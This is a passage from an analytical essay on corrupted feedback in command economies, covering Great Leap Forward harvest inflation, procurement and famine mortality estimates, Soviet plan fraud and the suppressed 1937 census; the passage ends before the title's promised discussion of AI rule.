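# Corrupted feedback in centralised regimes: the Great Leap famine, Soviet statistics, Chernobyl, and what they imply for rule by AI

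## What is corrupted feedback?

In 1959 China exported 4.16 million tons more grain than it imported, its highest net exports of the 1950s and 1960s. That year's harvest was about 15 percent smaller than the previous year's, and peasants were starving. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, estimate that there were about four million more deaths than normal in 1959 alone. They argue that the leadership in Beijing kept exporting grain because the provinces had reported enormous harvests. The provinces had done so because Mao Zedong, the head of the Communist Party, promoted supporters of the Great Leap Forward, his programme of rapid growth, and removed officials who urged caution. Other explanations include that Mao knew of the deaths and accepted them.

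If Fan and colleagues are right, the exports are a case of corrupted feedback. Feedback is corrupted when people falsify or withhold information about a policy's results because the authority that needs the information has given them incentives to do so. The word feedback comes from engineering, where it means returning a system's output to whatever controls the system. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating off when its thermometer reads 20 degrees. If somebody holds a match under the thermometer, the heating goes off and the room stays cold. In a government, subordinates are usually the ones who distort the information, because they expect to be punished for bad results.

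Honest error differs from corrupted feedback because nobody gains from it. A statistician who estimates harvests from too few fields will overestimate in some years and underestimate in others. But all twenty-two Chinese provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated their grain output in 1958, by between 13.4 percent and about 308 percent. A shared flaw in method could also push every estimate upward, but there is evidence that some officials had better figures than the ones they sent. Xue Muqiao, a former head of China's National Bureau of Statistics, recalled advising provincial statistical directors to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders and to keep the real numbers to themselves in case Beijing asked for them later.

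Xue's advice also shows how corrupted feedback differs from a lack of data. A government can fix a lack of data by sending people out to count. That doesn't work when the people who counted are hiding the result, because they will keep hiding it if they count again under the same threats.

The definition also excludes a ruler who knows the truth and does not care. If Mao knew how many people were dying and considered the deaths acceptable, the fault lay in his aims, and better reports would have saved nobody. This distinction is hard to apply because a ruler can keep himself ignorant by letting it be known that bad news is unwelcome, and because there are few records of what dictators privately believed.

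### Principals and agents

In economics, a principal gives an agent a task and relies on the agent's reports about it. If a householder who lives abroad hires a builder to mend the roof, the householder is the principal and the builder is the agent. The builder would like to do less work for the same pay, and knows far more than the householder about the state of the roof.

In *The Fundamental Problem of Command*, Harrison (2005) models a principal who gives orders that an agent may not refuse. With each order, the principal advances resources worth *w*. An obedient agent keeps *w* as a wage and hands over the planned output. A shirking agent takes *w*, ignores the order and saves effort worth *e*. An agent with trustworthy partners outside the hierarchy can steal the resources and invest them privately. In a single encounter, the agent always does better by shirking than by obeying, because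 *w* + *e* is more than *w*.

Repeating the arrangement helps the principal if he dismisses anyone who disobeys. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the agent gives to the next period's pay relative to this period's. Obeying in every period is then worth *w* + δ*w* + δ²*w* + …, or *w*/(1 − δ). The agent prefers to obey when this is greater than *w* + *e*, the wage plus the effort saved by shirking once. If the wage is 10 and the saved effort is worth 5, an agent with a δ of 0.9 compares 100 with 15 and obeys. An agent who expects to lose the post soon anyway, and so has a δ of only 0.3, compares about 14 with 15 and shirks.

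All this assumes that the principal can see what he received. Harrison points out that a principal who cannot tell full output from none has little hope of solving the problem. The threat of dismissal depends on a report, which the agent very often writes. A heavier penalty therefore gives the agent more reason to do the work and, where checking is weak, more reason to lie about it.

In a government, this relation repeats at many levels. In the Soviet Union, each boss below Stalin was the agent of a superior and the principal of those below. A minister who suspected a factory director of lying about output had a reason to let the lie pass, because the minister had to answer for the same shortfall to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee. Small exaggerations also compound. If officials at four levels each add 10 percent to the figure they receive, the number that reaches the top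 is 46 percent too high.

### How a command economy works

The Soviet Union and Mao's China were both one-party states that ran most of their economies by order. The state owned most enterprises, and a factory director typically worked for a ministry. Officials passed orders down the hierarchy and information up it. In this report, "the centre" means the decision-makers at the top, either the Politburo in Moscow or the leadership in Beijing.

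The state gave orders mainly through a plan, which set each producer an output quota. A Soviet saying held that the plan was the law, and superiors judged managers by how fully they met it. In farming, the equivalent was procurement, the compulsory delivery of grain to the state. From 1953 the Chinese state was the only lawful buyer and seller of grain, so when it set a procurement quota too high, it took food that villagers needed and could not lawfully buy from anyone else.

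The Soviet economy ran on provisional plans rather than a single fixed blueprint. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005) surveys research in the Soviet archives, which opened after 1991. Nearly every plan in the files of ministries and enterprises was labelled "draft" or "preliminary", and searches of the ministerial archives had found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939. Superiors changed quotas mid-quarter or even mid-month. Ministries protected themselves by withholding information they owed to Gosplan, the state planning commission, and by submitting their own proposals at the last minute. Subordinates therefore used reports to negotiate their next orders as well as to account for the last ones.

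Officials depended on the Party for their careers. Harrison puts the Soviet *nomenklatura*, the network of official posts through which power passed downward, at about a million positions. Because the state owned most employers, an official who lost the Party's favour had few other places to work, so dismissal was a much greater threat than it is to the manager of a private firm. The state also controlled the newspapers. During the Great Leap, the Chinese press reported one record harvest after another. The Soviet press exposed individual cases of fraud when the authorities thought them suitable for public education.

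### Four mechanisms

Feedback can go wrong in such a system in several ways, and one disaster may involve all of them.

The most familiar form of corrupted feedback is inflated reporting, in which subordinates overstate results to gain a reward or escape punishment. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives the example of a steelworks with a plan of 100 tons that claims 100 and delivers 70. The 30 nonexistent tons were called *pripiski*, Russian for "add-ons". The manager could expect a bonus, promotion or less supervision, and usually shared the gains with colleagues who might otherwise have revealed the fraud.

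When findings are suppressed, the centre itself corrupts the feedback by destroying or classifying true figures, or by punishing the people who produced them. The Soviet census of 1937 counted 162 million people, which, according to *The Failure of Demographic Statistics*, would have exposed Stalin's claims about population growth as false. The authorities kept the result secret, and between 1937 and 1939 the state executed three successive heads of its statistical administration. Stalin himself knew the preliminary results, which the head of statistics, Kraval' (1937), reported to him and to the head of government, Vyacheslav Molotov, on 11 February (*1937 - Report on the Census*). The suppression harmed everyone lower down who needed a true population figure. It also harmed the centre's own later supply of numbers, since each new head of statistics knew what had happened to the last.

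Compartmentalised secrecy uses rules to keep knowledge of faults from people in the same system who need it. Between 1930 and 1941 the Soviet leadership published almost 4,000 decrees and issued more than 28,000 secret ones, of which over 5,000 reached only a handful of people. The rules on secrecy were among the best-kept secrets, and Gregory and Harrison note that this sometimes made them hard to enforce. *Why Secrets?* (Harrison, 2004) treats such concealment as a choice that people inside the hierarchy made for their own ends. The ministries' conduct supports this view, since they refused to give Gosplan data on grounds of national security.

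The example with the gravest consequences is the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, lists missing feedback of operating experience and poor communication between designers and operators among the critical factors in its foreword. The foreword does not specify how much of this failure came from secrecy rules and how much from carelessness, and only the part caused by the rules counts as corrupted feedback.

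The last mechanism is the closing of outside channels. An outside channel is a source of information that the reporting hierarchy does not control, such as a market price, an independent newspaper or an instrument in another country. After China closed its private grain markets, local shortages could no longer be seen in rising prices. Harrison recalls the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that a market needs only partial and voluntary sharing of information. A trader who charges more for scarce grain reveals the scarcity out of self-interest, without having to report it. Chinese leaders did tour the countryside, but local officials staged what they saw. Closing outside channels removes information that would have contradicted the false figures already on record, so the other three mechanisms do far more harm.

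### Why the error conceals itself

Most policy failures become more visible as they grow, because more people suffer and complain. When feedback is corrupted, failures can become less visible as they grow, because the policy that causes the harm also determines the penalty for reporting it.

Suppose that the centre adopts a policy, stakes its authority on success and treats results as a test of loyalty. The policy fails, and local officials see the failure first. If an official reports it honestly, the centre may conclude that he was lazy or dishonest, or that he opposes the policy. *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a study of plan failures under Stalin, starts from the dictator's uncertainty about whether an order failed because the agent cheated or because the order was mistaken. If the dictator punishes failure in either case, an agent who reports that an order was mistaken can expect the same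 punishment as one who confesses to cheating, so the dictator stops receiving such reports.

An official falsely reports success. The centre takes the report as proof that the policy works and raises the target. By the next harvest the gap between the reports and the facts is wider, and an official who wants to tell the truth must also admit to last year's lie, so officials have more reason to stay silent as the damage grows.

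Punishment also changes who is left to speak. In 1929 Stalin's government purged Gosplan, whose specialists had been working out what the economy could do. One planning official of the time described colleagues who admitted in the corridors that they would rather stand up for high growth rates than sit in jail for low ones. Those growth rates were forecasts, but the lesson carried over easily to reports of results. Gregory and Harrison find that Gosplan afterwards limited its risk by doing as little as it could.

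Mao himself gave a fair description of the effect. In January 1962, after the worst of the famine, he told more than 7,000 officials in *Talk At An Enlarged Working Conference* (Mao, 1962) that without democracy "you have no understanding of what is happening down below", and that the leadership then bases its decisions on incorrect material. By democracy he meant open discussion under the Party's leadership, not competitive elections. He accepted primary responsibility for the centre's mistakes, but his examples of people who silence others were provincial and local Party secretaries, including one whose arrival had hushed a lively meeting during that same conference. In 1958, according to Fan and colleagues, Mao had himself forced Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who were in charge of economic planning, to confess openly to excessive caution. The speech is good evidence that he understood the mechanism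 by 1962, but weaker evidence that he had been its victim, because a ruler whose policy has killed millions has a strong motive to say that his subordinates kept him in ignorance.

### Three questions to ask of every case

Corrupted feedback differs from a lack of data, where nobody knew the truth, and from indifference, where the ruler knew it. To tell them apart, we have to establish which people knew what, and when. Saying that "the government" knew is too vague, because county officials may know something two years before anyone in the capital does, and a dictator may have the true census total while his own planners work with a false one. Letters and minutes are the best evidence. Where they are missing, historians have to infer knowledge from conduct, such as where an official sent grain when he had some to send, and such inferences can be interpreted in more than one way.

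Identifying who had reason to lie means asking what each person in the hierarchy stood to gain or lose from a true report. The answer varies from post to post, even within a dictatorship. Ministers answered to Stalin for output, so they had cause to exaggerate it. Gosplan did not answer for output, and Gregory and Harrison argue that Stalin kept it largely because he needed one small agency that could safely tell him the truth.

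The way the truth finally came out shows which channel the system had failed to close and how long the lie could last. The steelworks' customer finds the delivery 30 tons short as soon as it arrives, so the fraud survives only if the customer can be persuaded or frightened into silence. China's central government began nationwide famine relief in early 1961, after two years of mass death. The 1937 Soviet census remained secret until glasnost, the policy of openness Mikhail Gorbachev introduced in the second half of the 1980s, when most of the census's organisers were long dead.

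## How did false harvest reports turn into famine in the Great Leap Forward?

In the mid-1950s the central government still received bad news about harvests and acted on it. Fan and colleagues report that after the Yangtze flooded in 1954, the state cut its procurement in Hubei province from 1.95 million tonnes of grain to 1.5 million and sent in 450,000 tonnes from elsewhere. Peasants could also complain. *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* (Bernstein, 1984) quotes a 1956 speech in which Mao admitted that the state had taken too much grain in 1954–55 and that the peasants had criticised it. The "three quotas" policy of 1955 fixed the expected yield of each piece of land for three years and set procurement as a share of that yield. A village that grew more than expected could keep the extra.

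Five years later the same state was collecting grain from villages where people were starving. During those years, caution had become dangerous for officials. They had come to show their loyalty by reporting high harvests, and the state used the reported figures to set the next grain levy.

### Punishing caution

In June 1957 the Party announced that about 5 percent of the population were "rightists" sabotaging the revolution, and local officials set out to find 5 percent in their own areas. An overview of the Leap from the Association for Asian Studies estimates that half a million or more people were labelled rightists. The label ruined their careers and sent many of them to labour camps.

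Mao soon used similar language against his own colleagues. In November 1957 he declared in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. At conferences in Nanning, Chengdu and Wuhan in 1958, he accused Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun of "rightist conservatism" until they confessed. Zhou had argued with Mao about the pace of industrialisation as recently as 1956 without facing such a penalty. Other provincial leaders could see that Pan Fusheng, the leader of Henan province, lost his post for being cautious, while Ke Qingshi, who strongly supported Mao, rose to the Politburo.

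The Leap also gave the Party tighter control over the villages. In the summer of 1958 officials in Henan began experimenting with people's communes, and in August the Politburo approved them for the whole country, according to the Taiwanese publication Taiwan Today. Some 26,500 communes, typically of about 5,500 households each, came to run farming, industry, schools and kitchens. The sociologist Lu (2007), in *Comment les « spoutniks » sont montés au ciel*, argues that no earlier Chinese government could have carried out such a campaign, because an emperor's officials had no direct control below the county. The Communist Party had added a level of government below the county and made village leaders answer to it, so pressure from Beijing could reach individual fields.

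### The contest for record yields

On 8 June 1958 the *People's Daily* reported that a cooperative in Suiping county, Henan, had harvested 2,105 jin of wheat per mu on its experimental plot. A jin is half a kilogram and a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare, so the claim comes to 15.8 tonnes per hectare. Fan and colleagues give the figure as 2,015 jin, or 15.1 tonnes. The world record at the time was 1,497 jin, or 11.2 tonnes. Four days later the same cooperative claimed 3,530 jin. By 22 September a state farm in Qinghai, in the far west, had claimed about 8,585 jin, or 64 tonnes per hectare.

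The claims for rice were even more exaggerated. In September, a commune in Guangxi reported 130,435 jin per mu, or nearly 100 kilograms of grain per square metre. People called these records "sputniks", after the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the year before.

Lu describes how the Guangxi commune faked its harvest. Its members took nearly ripe rice from 18 mu and replanted it on a little more than one. At normal yields, the rice from 18 mu would have weighed only about 13,000 jin. At the weighing, they carried the same grain out on one side and back in on the other until the total reached 130,000 jin, so everyone who took part must have known the figure was false.

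The pressure to compete came down the hierarchy level by level. Mao used the term "white flag" for backward, bourgeois thinking, and officials whose superiors labelled them white flags could face anything from criticism to dismissal. In September 1958 the Party committee of Chuxiong, a prefecture in the south-western province of Yunnan, ordered its counties to launch sputniks to surpass the rest of the country. It warned that wherever effort slackened, the county's leaders would be the first to suffer. Officials at each level protected themselves by promising more than their superiors had asked for, so the demands that reached the villages were often impossible to meet.

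In one Hubei township, the Party called together about 150 cooperative leaders and asked for a volunteer to grow a sweet potato weighing 10,000 jin, or five tonnes. None of them believed it could be done, but none dared say so. The meeting ran from six in the morning until five the next morning, without food or rest, until a man named Zhang gave in and volunteered. *“卫星”是如何上天的* (2008), a Chinese version of the article, adds that Zhang planned to drain the cooperative's reservoir to make a bed for the plant. The villagers, who needed the water for their rice, got his father and two uncles to talk him out of it. Lu found few other cases of villagers openly defeating such a plan.

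Officials who reported honestly could fare much worse. In Linzhang county, Hebei, the leadership had set targets of 400 and 800 jin per mu. When village officials reported their real yields, the leadership had the officials of four villages arrested overnight. Peasants who doubted the targets faced public "debates", where officials gave them political labels that could lead to prison. In one production brigade in Anhui, officials had at some point withheld food from 373 of 1,181 people as punishment. These local cases do not show how common arrests were across China, but an official did not need to see many arrests to conclude that honest reporting was dangerous.

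The exaggeration soon spread from experimental plots to the harvest totals of whole provinces. Fan and colleagues compare what twenty-two provinces reported to Beijing for 1958 with later estimates of what they had really grown:

| Province | Reported harvest (million tonnes) | Real harvest (million tonnes) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177% |
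| Anhui | 22.5 | 8.9 | 154% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13.4% |

The twenty-two provinces together claimed to have grown about 417 million tonnes of grain but grew about 186 million. Hebei, Anhui, Hubei and Jiangsu all reported exactly 22.5 million tonnes, although their real harvests ranged from 8.4 to 11.1 million. Four provinces are unlikely to have got the same figure by counting. Jilin, which reported most accurately, specialised in heavy industry, so its leaders may have had less to gain from exaggerating the grain harvest.

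The figures for real harvests are uncertain too. An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, suspect that the accepted national total for 1958, 200 million tonnes, is closer to a guess than a proper estimate. But even a 20 percent error would leave a huge gap between the harvest and the claims. At one point the forecast for the year was 525 million tonnes. In November Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, had already allowed for local exaggeration when he told Mao that the harvest was about 425 million tonnes, and 375 million at worst.

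### How a boast became a levy

In 1958 the government dropped the three quotas and began to base procurement on the estimated harvest for the coming year. An inflated report could now lead the state to take grain that a village needed to eat.

Suppose a district harvests 100 tonnes of grain and needs 60 to feed its people, and the state takes 30 percent of whatever harvest the district reports. If the district reports 100 tonnes, the state takes 30 and leaves 70, which is enough. If it reports 200, the state takes 60 and leaves 40, a third less than people need. Once the report exceeds about 133 tonnes, the state takes more than the 40 tonnes the district can spare, so the district can exaggerate by a third before anybody goes hungry. Of the twenty-two provinces, only Jilin and Shaanxi exaggerated by less than that.

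Something very like this happened in Guangshan county, Henan. Officials there reported a harvest of 239,280 tonnes when the real one was 88,392. They set the levy at 75,500 tonnes, which was 32 percent of the reported harvest but 85 percent of the real one, and collected 62,500. Explaining the shortfall truthfully would have meant admitting the false report, so they accused the peasants of hiding grain and launched a brutal campaign to find it. An and colleagues take these figures from the journalist Jasper Becker.

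Procurement across China was less extreme than in Guangshan. Thirty percent of the reported 1958 harvest of 375 million tonnes would have been about 112 million, and the state collected less than half of that. But procurement rose from 46 million tonnes in 1957 to 52 million in 1958 and 64 million in 1959, while the harvest fell to about 170 million in 1959. Bernstein gives the state's share of output as 28 percent in 1957 and 45 percent in 1959, before it resold some grain to villages that were short. Two Chinese economists he quotes put the 1959 share after resales at over 28 percent, compared with the usual 15 to 20 percent. Grain left in the countryside fell from 273 kilograms per person in 1957 to 193 in 1959 and 182 in 1960.

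False reports were probably not the only reason for the higher levies. Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, writes that Mao ordered the Party in March 1959 to procure up to a third of the grain, and argues that he did so knowing what was happening in the villages. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* puts more weight on a planning system that could not easily collect new information or respond to it. Bernstein, however, attributes the excessive levies to misjudgement caused by false reports. He contrasts them with the Soviet procurements of 1932–33, which Stalin's government deliberately pushed to the maximum whatever the effect on the peasants.

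### Spending a surplus that did not exist

The levy was one of several decisions that were based on the false harvest reports. By the second half of 1958 China's leaders were worrying about where to store the grain they thought they had. Mao proposed sowing less of it so that the soil could recover. The area under grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 128 million in 1958 and 116 million in 1959. In 1959 Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, imagined a future in which China would need only a third of its farmland for grain, and could use another third for cash crops and trees and leave the rest fallow. The government never fully carried out this plan.

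The reported surpluses also made it seem safe to move workers out of farming. About 41 million people, a fifth of the farm workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958. Some 17 million went to work in rural iron, steel and other heavy industry, much of it in backyard furnaces of mud and brick, and 16 million moved to the cities. With too few workers to bring in the harvest, grain rotted in the fields. A former commune official in Henan remembered 1958 as "a year of bumper crops without a bumper harvest". Meanwhile, communal kitchens served free meals, and survivors recall eating contests.

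The government also sold grain abroad. Net exports rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 1957 to 2.66 million in 1958 and 4.16 million in 1959, when China imported only 2,000 tonnes. Net exports in 1960 were still 2.66 million tonnes. The 1959 exports would have fed about 15 million people for a year at the amount per person that villagers had kept in 1957.

These decisions could not simply be reversed once the truth was out, because hungry people farm badly. An and colleagues build this into a model of the disaster. Let *h*ₜ be a peasant's physical capacity for work in year *t*. A fraction *s* of last year's capacity carries over, and the food eaten this year, *c*ₜ, adds to it:

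*h*ₜ = *s* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *c*ₜ

Each worker's output rises with *h*ₜ. The worker's food next year is this year's output minus the state's levy. In their simulation, the planners move workers to industry and raise the levy because they expect collective farming to raise productivity by 40 percent, when it actually lowers it by 5 percent. Output falls in the first year because there are fewer farmers. In the second year the planners discover their mistake and send workers back to the land, but output falls further because the farmers have been underfed. If the planners take another year to find out, the collapse is deeper and lasts longer.

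The real sequence was similar. The harvest fell from 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and 143.5 million in 1960, and had barely begun to recover in 1961. In *The Great Leap Forward*, Li and Yang attribute 61 percent of the fall to government policy, down from more than 80 percent in their 2001 draft. Neither figure measures the effect of false reports alone. Mao was in a hurry to industrialise and believed that collective farming would multiply yields, so he might have made some of the same mistakes with accurate statistics.

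### Why nothing contradicted the reports

The state had closed the private grain markets and set grain prices itself, so prices did not rise when a village ran short of food. Planners in Beijing could not detect the shortage from prices, and merchants could not lawfully profit by selling grain there.

Beijing also gave up some of its ability to monitor grain stocks. Under a new arrangement in 1958, each province delivered a fixed net amount of grain to the centre, or received a fixed amount from it, and managed the rest itself. Local officials already ran the granaries day to day. A province could release grain to a starving county without the central accounts showing it. The National Bureau of Statistics could not supply the missing information, because it had no local offices of its own and relied on bureaus that local governments controlled.

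The newspapers made things worse. The *People's Daily* and the state news agency, Xinhua, reported 39 agricultural "sputniks", or claimed record harvests, between early June and mid-November 1958. One magazine photograph showed four children standing on a rice crop in Hubei that was supposedly dense enough to hold them. Because the press printed records and no failures, officials could learn from it only how far they were behind the claimed records. Leaders in Beijing read their own subordinates' claims in the newspapers and could easily mistake them for independent confirmation.

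Leaders also learned little from visiting the countryside. When Mao toured, local officials transplanted crops along his route to make the fields look impossibly dense. Visiting leaders had often made clear what they hoped to see. A CIA study of the communes describes Liu Shaoqi touring the provinces in 1958 with boundless optimism about economic growth. Officials receiving such a guest could tell that poor fields would be unwelcome.

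### The Lushan meeting

In the first half of 1959 the government moderated some of its policies, and it seemed that the leadership might correct itself. Mao said that Stalin had "drained the pond to catch the fish" in dealing with the peasants, and that China now had the same illness. He was thinking mainly of what the communes were taking from their members.

That summer the Party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister and a long-standing associate of Mao's, gave Mao a private letter. Peng began with the Leap's successes and blamed no individual for its failures. He warned of exaggerated reports, waste and fanaticism, and asked for an earnest analysis of the mistakes. He did not mention famine. Mao treated the letter as a personal attack and made the leaders choose between Peng and himself. They chose Mao, and Peng lost his post and spent the rest of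 the Leap under house arrest.

Peng, one of the most powerful men in the country, had raised the problem of false reporting politely and in private. A county official considering the same had far less protection. Fan and colleagues argue that Peng's fall frightened local officials into reporting high yields and concealing deaths. His fall also revived the Leap just as the harvest was failing.

Yet some of the truth had reached the leadership by then. On 22 August 1959 the government cut its official figure for the 1958 harvest from 375 million tonnes to 250 million. Even the lower figure would have been by far the biggest harvest in Chinese history, so a planner who believed it could still think there was grain to spare.

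A few local officials did report grain shortages to Beijing in 1959. The centre expressed concern but sent no grain, and told them to solve the problem themselves. Some months later they reported that the shortage was under control, although it had become worse, and the correspondence ended.

### Relief

By the summer of 1960 peasants were dying in huge numbers. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960, while local leaders hid the famine and stopped refugees from leaving. According to Fan and colleagues, Mao learned of the Xinyang disaster on 24 October 1960, though historians dispute how much he already knew about hunger elsewhere.

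Mao then sent members of the central leadership to different regions to find out what was happening. He also asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw, which suggests that he no longer trusted the usual reports, or even his colleagues. In early 1961 Liu Shaoqi, who had toured the provinces as an enthusiast for the Leap three years earlier, spent two months in his home area in Hunan. He told people there that some officials had reported yields of thousands of jin per mu, that the Central Committee had known only how to procure more grain, and that people had starved as a result.

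The government now reversed most of the Leap. It raised grain imports from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961, and cut procurement from 46.5 million tonnes to 36.6 million. It sent millions of workers back to the land and had more land sown with grain. Fan and colleagues estimate that excess deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to about 2 million in 1961. They fell even though villagers on average kept less grain in 1961 than in either of the two previous years. Better distribution evidently saved many lives before the food supply increased.

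At the conference of 7,000 officials in January 1962, Mao faced more criticism from within the Party than ever before, and afterwards Liu largely took over running affairs. In August Mao said the trouble had been "excessive procurements where there was not enough grain but we insisted that there was". He attributed this to the inexperience of many people.

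## How much of the famine did misinformation cause, and what did Mao know?

Mao's 1962 explanation does not show how many people died because the state believed in grain that did not exist, or whether Mao himself believed in it. Nobody has measured those deaths directly. Economists have come closest by studying where officials sent the grain, while historians have tried to establish which reports Mao saw.

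### Counting the dead

The government did not publish its population registers for the famine years until the early 1980s, and scholars still disagree about the death toll. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, cite estimates ranging from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale in 1981, to 45 million, by Dikötter. Garnaut (2014), in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine*, reports that several groups of demographers estimated 27 to 30 million deaths, while the Chinese demographer Jiang Zhenghua estimated 17 million. The journalist Yang Jisheng endorsed 36 million in *Tombstone*, his history of the famine.

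The disagreement is partly about how many people would have died without the famine. *The Demography of China's 1958-61 Famine* (Zhao and Reimondos, 2012) gives official death rates of 10.8 per 1,000 people in 1957 and 25.4 per 1,000 in 1960. If 1957 was a normal year, the increase of 14.6 per 1,000 in a population of about 665 million amounts to 9.7 million excess deaths in 1960 alone.

But the registers missed many deaths. A survey of 30 million people in 1953 found a death rate of 17 per 1,000, when the registers showed 14. *Population Change during China's "Three Years of Hardship" (1959-1961)* (Sun, 2016) cites this survey as a reason to raise the baseline death rate. If the registers missed the same share of deaths in 1957, the true rate that year was about 13.1, and adjusting only that rate lowers the excess for 1960 to 8.2 million deaths. If they missed the same share in 1960 as well,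 the true rate for 1960 was about 30.8, and the excess rises to 11.8 million. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether registration got better or worse during the famine. Sun's argument implies that it got better, because many provinces only began to enforce a 1958 registration law around 1960. Yet local officials were hiding deaths at the time, as they did in Xinyang.

Births also fell, from an average of 6.4 children per woman in 1957 to 3.3 in 1961. Zhao and Reimondos put the shortfall at 15 to 30 million births. A calculation that compares China's population in 1962 with the level that earlier growth would have produced includes these missing births as well as deaths, so it does not measure deaths alone.

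A small minority of writers deny that there was mass death. Sun, a mathematician, accepts at most 2.5 million "nutritional fatalities", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Advancing a milder version of Mao's calamities*. Yang Songlin, a retired official, puts excess deaths at 2.6 to 4 million in *There Were 2.6–4 Million Deaths in the Three Years of Difficulty* (2021).

Sun starts from a real discrepancy in the data. When few people enter or leave a country, its population should change each year by births minus deaths. In 1960 China's registered population fell by 10 million, but registered deaths exceeded births by only 3 million. Between 1960 and 1964, 26.44 million people disappeared from the registers without a recorded death. Sun attributes this to migration. He estimates that 11.62 million peasants who had moved to the cities were on two registers until officials cancelled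 the duplicates, and that another 14.82 million, whom the state later sent back to their villages, failed to register there. Some of the people who disappeared from the registers were fictitious. When Shandong counted its rural population in 1959, it found that communes, mines, schools and other units had invented 1.52 million people to get more grain.

Yang Jisheng asked what the 14.82 million had eaten, since people had to register to get ration coupons. Sun replies that villagers did not need coupons because their collective gave them grain in return for work.

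Even if Sun is right about the migrants, people moving without telling the authorities does not explain the increase in registered deaths. The official death rate implies about 17 million deaths in 1960, compared with about 7 million in 1957. Sun can reduce this increase only by arguing that millions of ordinary deaths went unrecorded before the famine.

Other evidence does not depend on the registers. In 1982 interviewers asked more than 310,000 women about the children they had borne and which had survived, and a survey in 1988 covered nearly half a million. Zhao and Reimondos find that the women's answers show a sharp rise in child deaths during the famine. The surveys could not reach families in which no woman had lived to be interviewed, so they probably understate the deaths. The censuses also show that the number of people over 65 fell between 1953 and 1964, even though China's population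 grew from 567 million to 695 million. Garnaut notes that Yang Songlin himself pointed this out. The evidence that well over ten million people died is therefore strong, although the true number could be 17 million or twice that.

### Following the grain

Fan and colleagues have no direct record of what Beijing knew in 1959, so they infer it from what officials did with grain. Beijing decided how much grain each province had to ship out or would receive. From 1958, provincial governments decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to villages that could not feed themselves. Officials normally kept these sales to a minimum in order to feed the cities, so a jump in sales suggests that a province's leaders knew its villages were short of food. If Beijing also knew and wanted to help, it should have taken less grain from that province.

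To test this, they use figures for each province *i* and year *t* from 1954 to 1966 and estimate an equation that, simplified, is:

*y*ᵢₜ = *a*ₜ*F*ᵢₜ + controls + error

Here *y*ᵢₜ is either the grain shipped out of the province or the grain sold back to its villages, minus the average for 1955–57. *F*ᵢₜ is the severity of the famine there. *a*ₜ, estimated separately for each year, measures how strongly officials adjusted the flow of grain to the severity of the famine. The controls allow for lasting differences between provinces, nationwide changes in each year, population, urbanisation, total procurement and rainfall.

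Fan and colleagues measure severity in four ways: the fall in the harvest, the official death rate, the number of people in the 1990 census born in each year, and the deaths of young children recorded in the 1988 survey. They use harvest figures that statisticians corrected after the famine, so Beijing did not have them at the time.

The harvest results are the easiest to interpret because everything is in tonnes. For every 100 tonnes by which a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average, the two flows changed as follows:

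| Year | Grain shipped out of the province | Grain sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 28 tonnes less | 22 tonnes more |
| 1956 | 29 tonnes less | 26 tonnes more |
| 1958 | no clear change | 13 tonnes more |
| 1959 | no clear change | 15 tonnes more |
| 1960 | no clear change | 11 tonnes more |
| 1961 | 12 tonnes less | 5 tonnes more |

Beijing took less grain from provinces with bad harvests in 1954 and 1956, which were years of serious flooding, but did not do so again until 1961. Throughout the famine, provincial officials sold more grain to villages that were short of it. Fan and colleagues conclude that the provinces knew about the famine by 1959, while Beijing remained largely unaware until the end of 1960. Grain stocks also fell most in the provinces with the worst harvests, which fits a later remark by Li Xiannian, the vice premier in charge of economic planning, that local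 officials often used stored grain without telling Beijing.

Some of the results are weaker than Fan and colleagues suggest. When they use the official death rate, the increase in grain sold back in 1959 is only marginally significant, and it is not significant at all once they control for the share of Party members in each province, a rough measure of local radicalism. Deaths are also an awkward measure of severity. Provinces with more deaths shipped out more grain in 1959, but shipping grain out of a hungry province kills people, so the shipments may have caused the deaths.

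A bigger difficulty is that the 1958 reform fixed the provinces' deliveries to Beijing on the basis of 1957 levels. That alone might have stopped deliveries from responding to bad harvests. But the rules allowed exceptions in severe emergencies, and a well-informed leadership could still have made those exceptions.

The inference also assumes that Beijing could have sent relief and would have wanted to. It probably could have, since state granaries held 16.5 million tonnes in 1960, enough to feed about 60 million people for a year at the amount villagers had kept per person in 1957, and relief worked quickly once it began. Whether Beijing wanted to is much harder to establish, because the grain shipments are also consistent with a leader who knew about the deaths and accepted them.

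Fan and colleagues give reasons to think that Mao would have acted. The peasants were the Party's main supporters, famines had helped to bring down earlier dynasties, and the disaster cost him authority in 1962. These are reasonable arguments about Mao's character and interests, but the regressions cannot test them. The cut in the area sown with grain is better evidence. A callous ruler might let peasants starve to export their grain, but he would have no reason to grow less of it. But Mao proposed the cut in 1958, so it is weak evidence of what he believed by 1960.

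Fan and colleagues issued the study as a Princeton working paper in 2016 and labelled it a preliminary draft. The economics index IDEAS lists no later version. The draft contains some minor errors, such as dating the Lushan meeting to November 1959. Its main result needs replication more than most results do.

If the result holds, relief that began a year earlier and worked as well as it did in 1961 might have saved roughly 8 million people, nearly half of the deaths Fan and colleagues count. This estimate is crude, and it again assumes that Beijing would have acted on the truth.

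### Rigid quotas and ambitious officials

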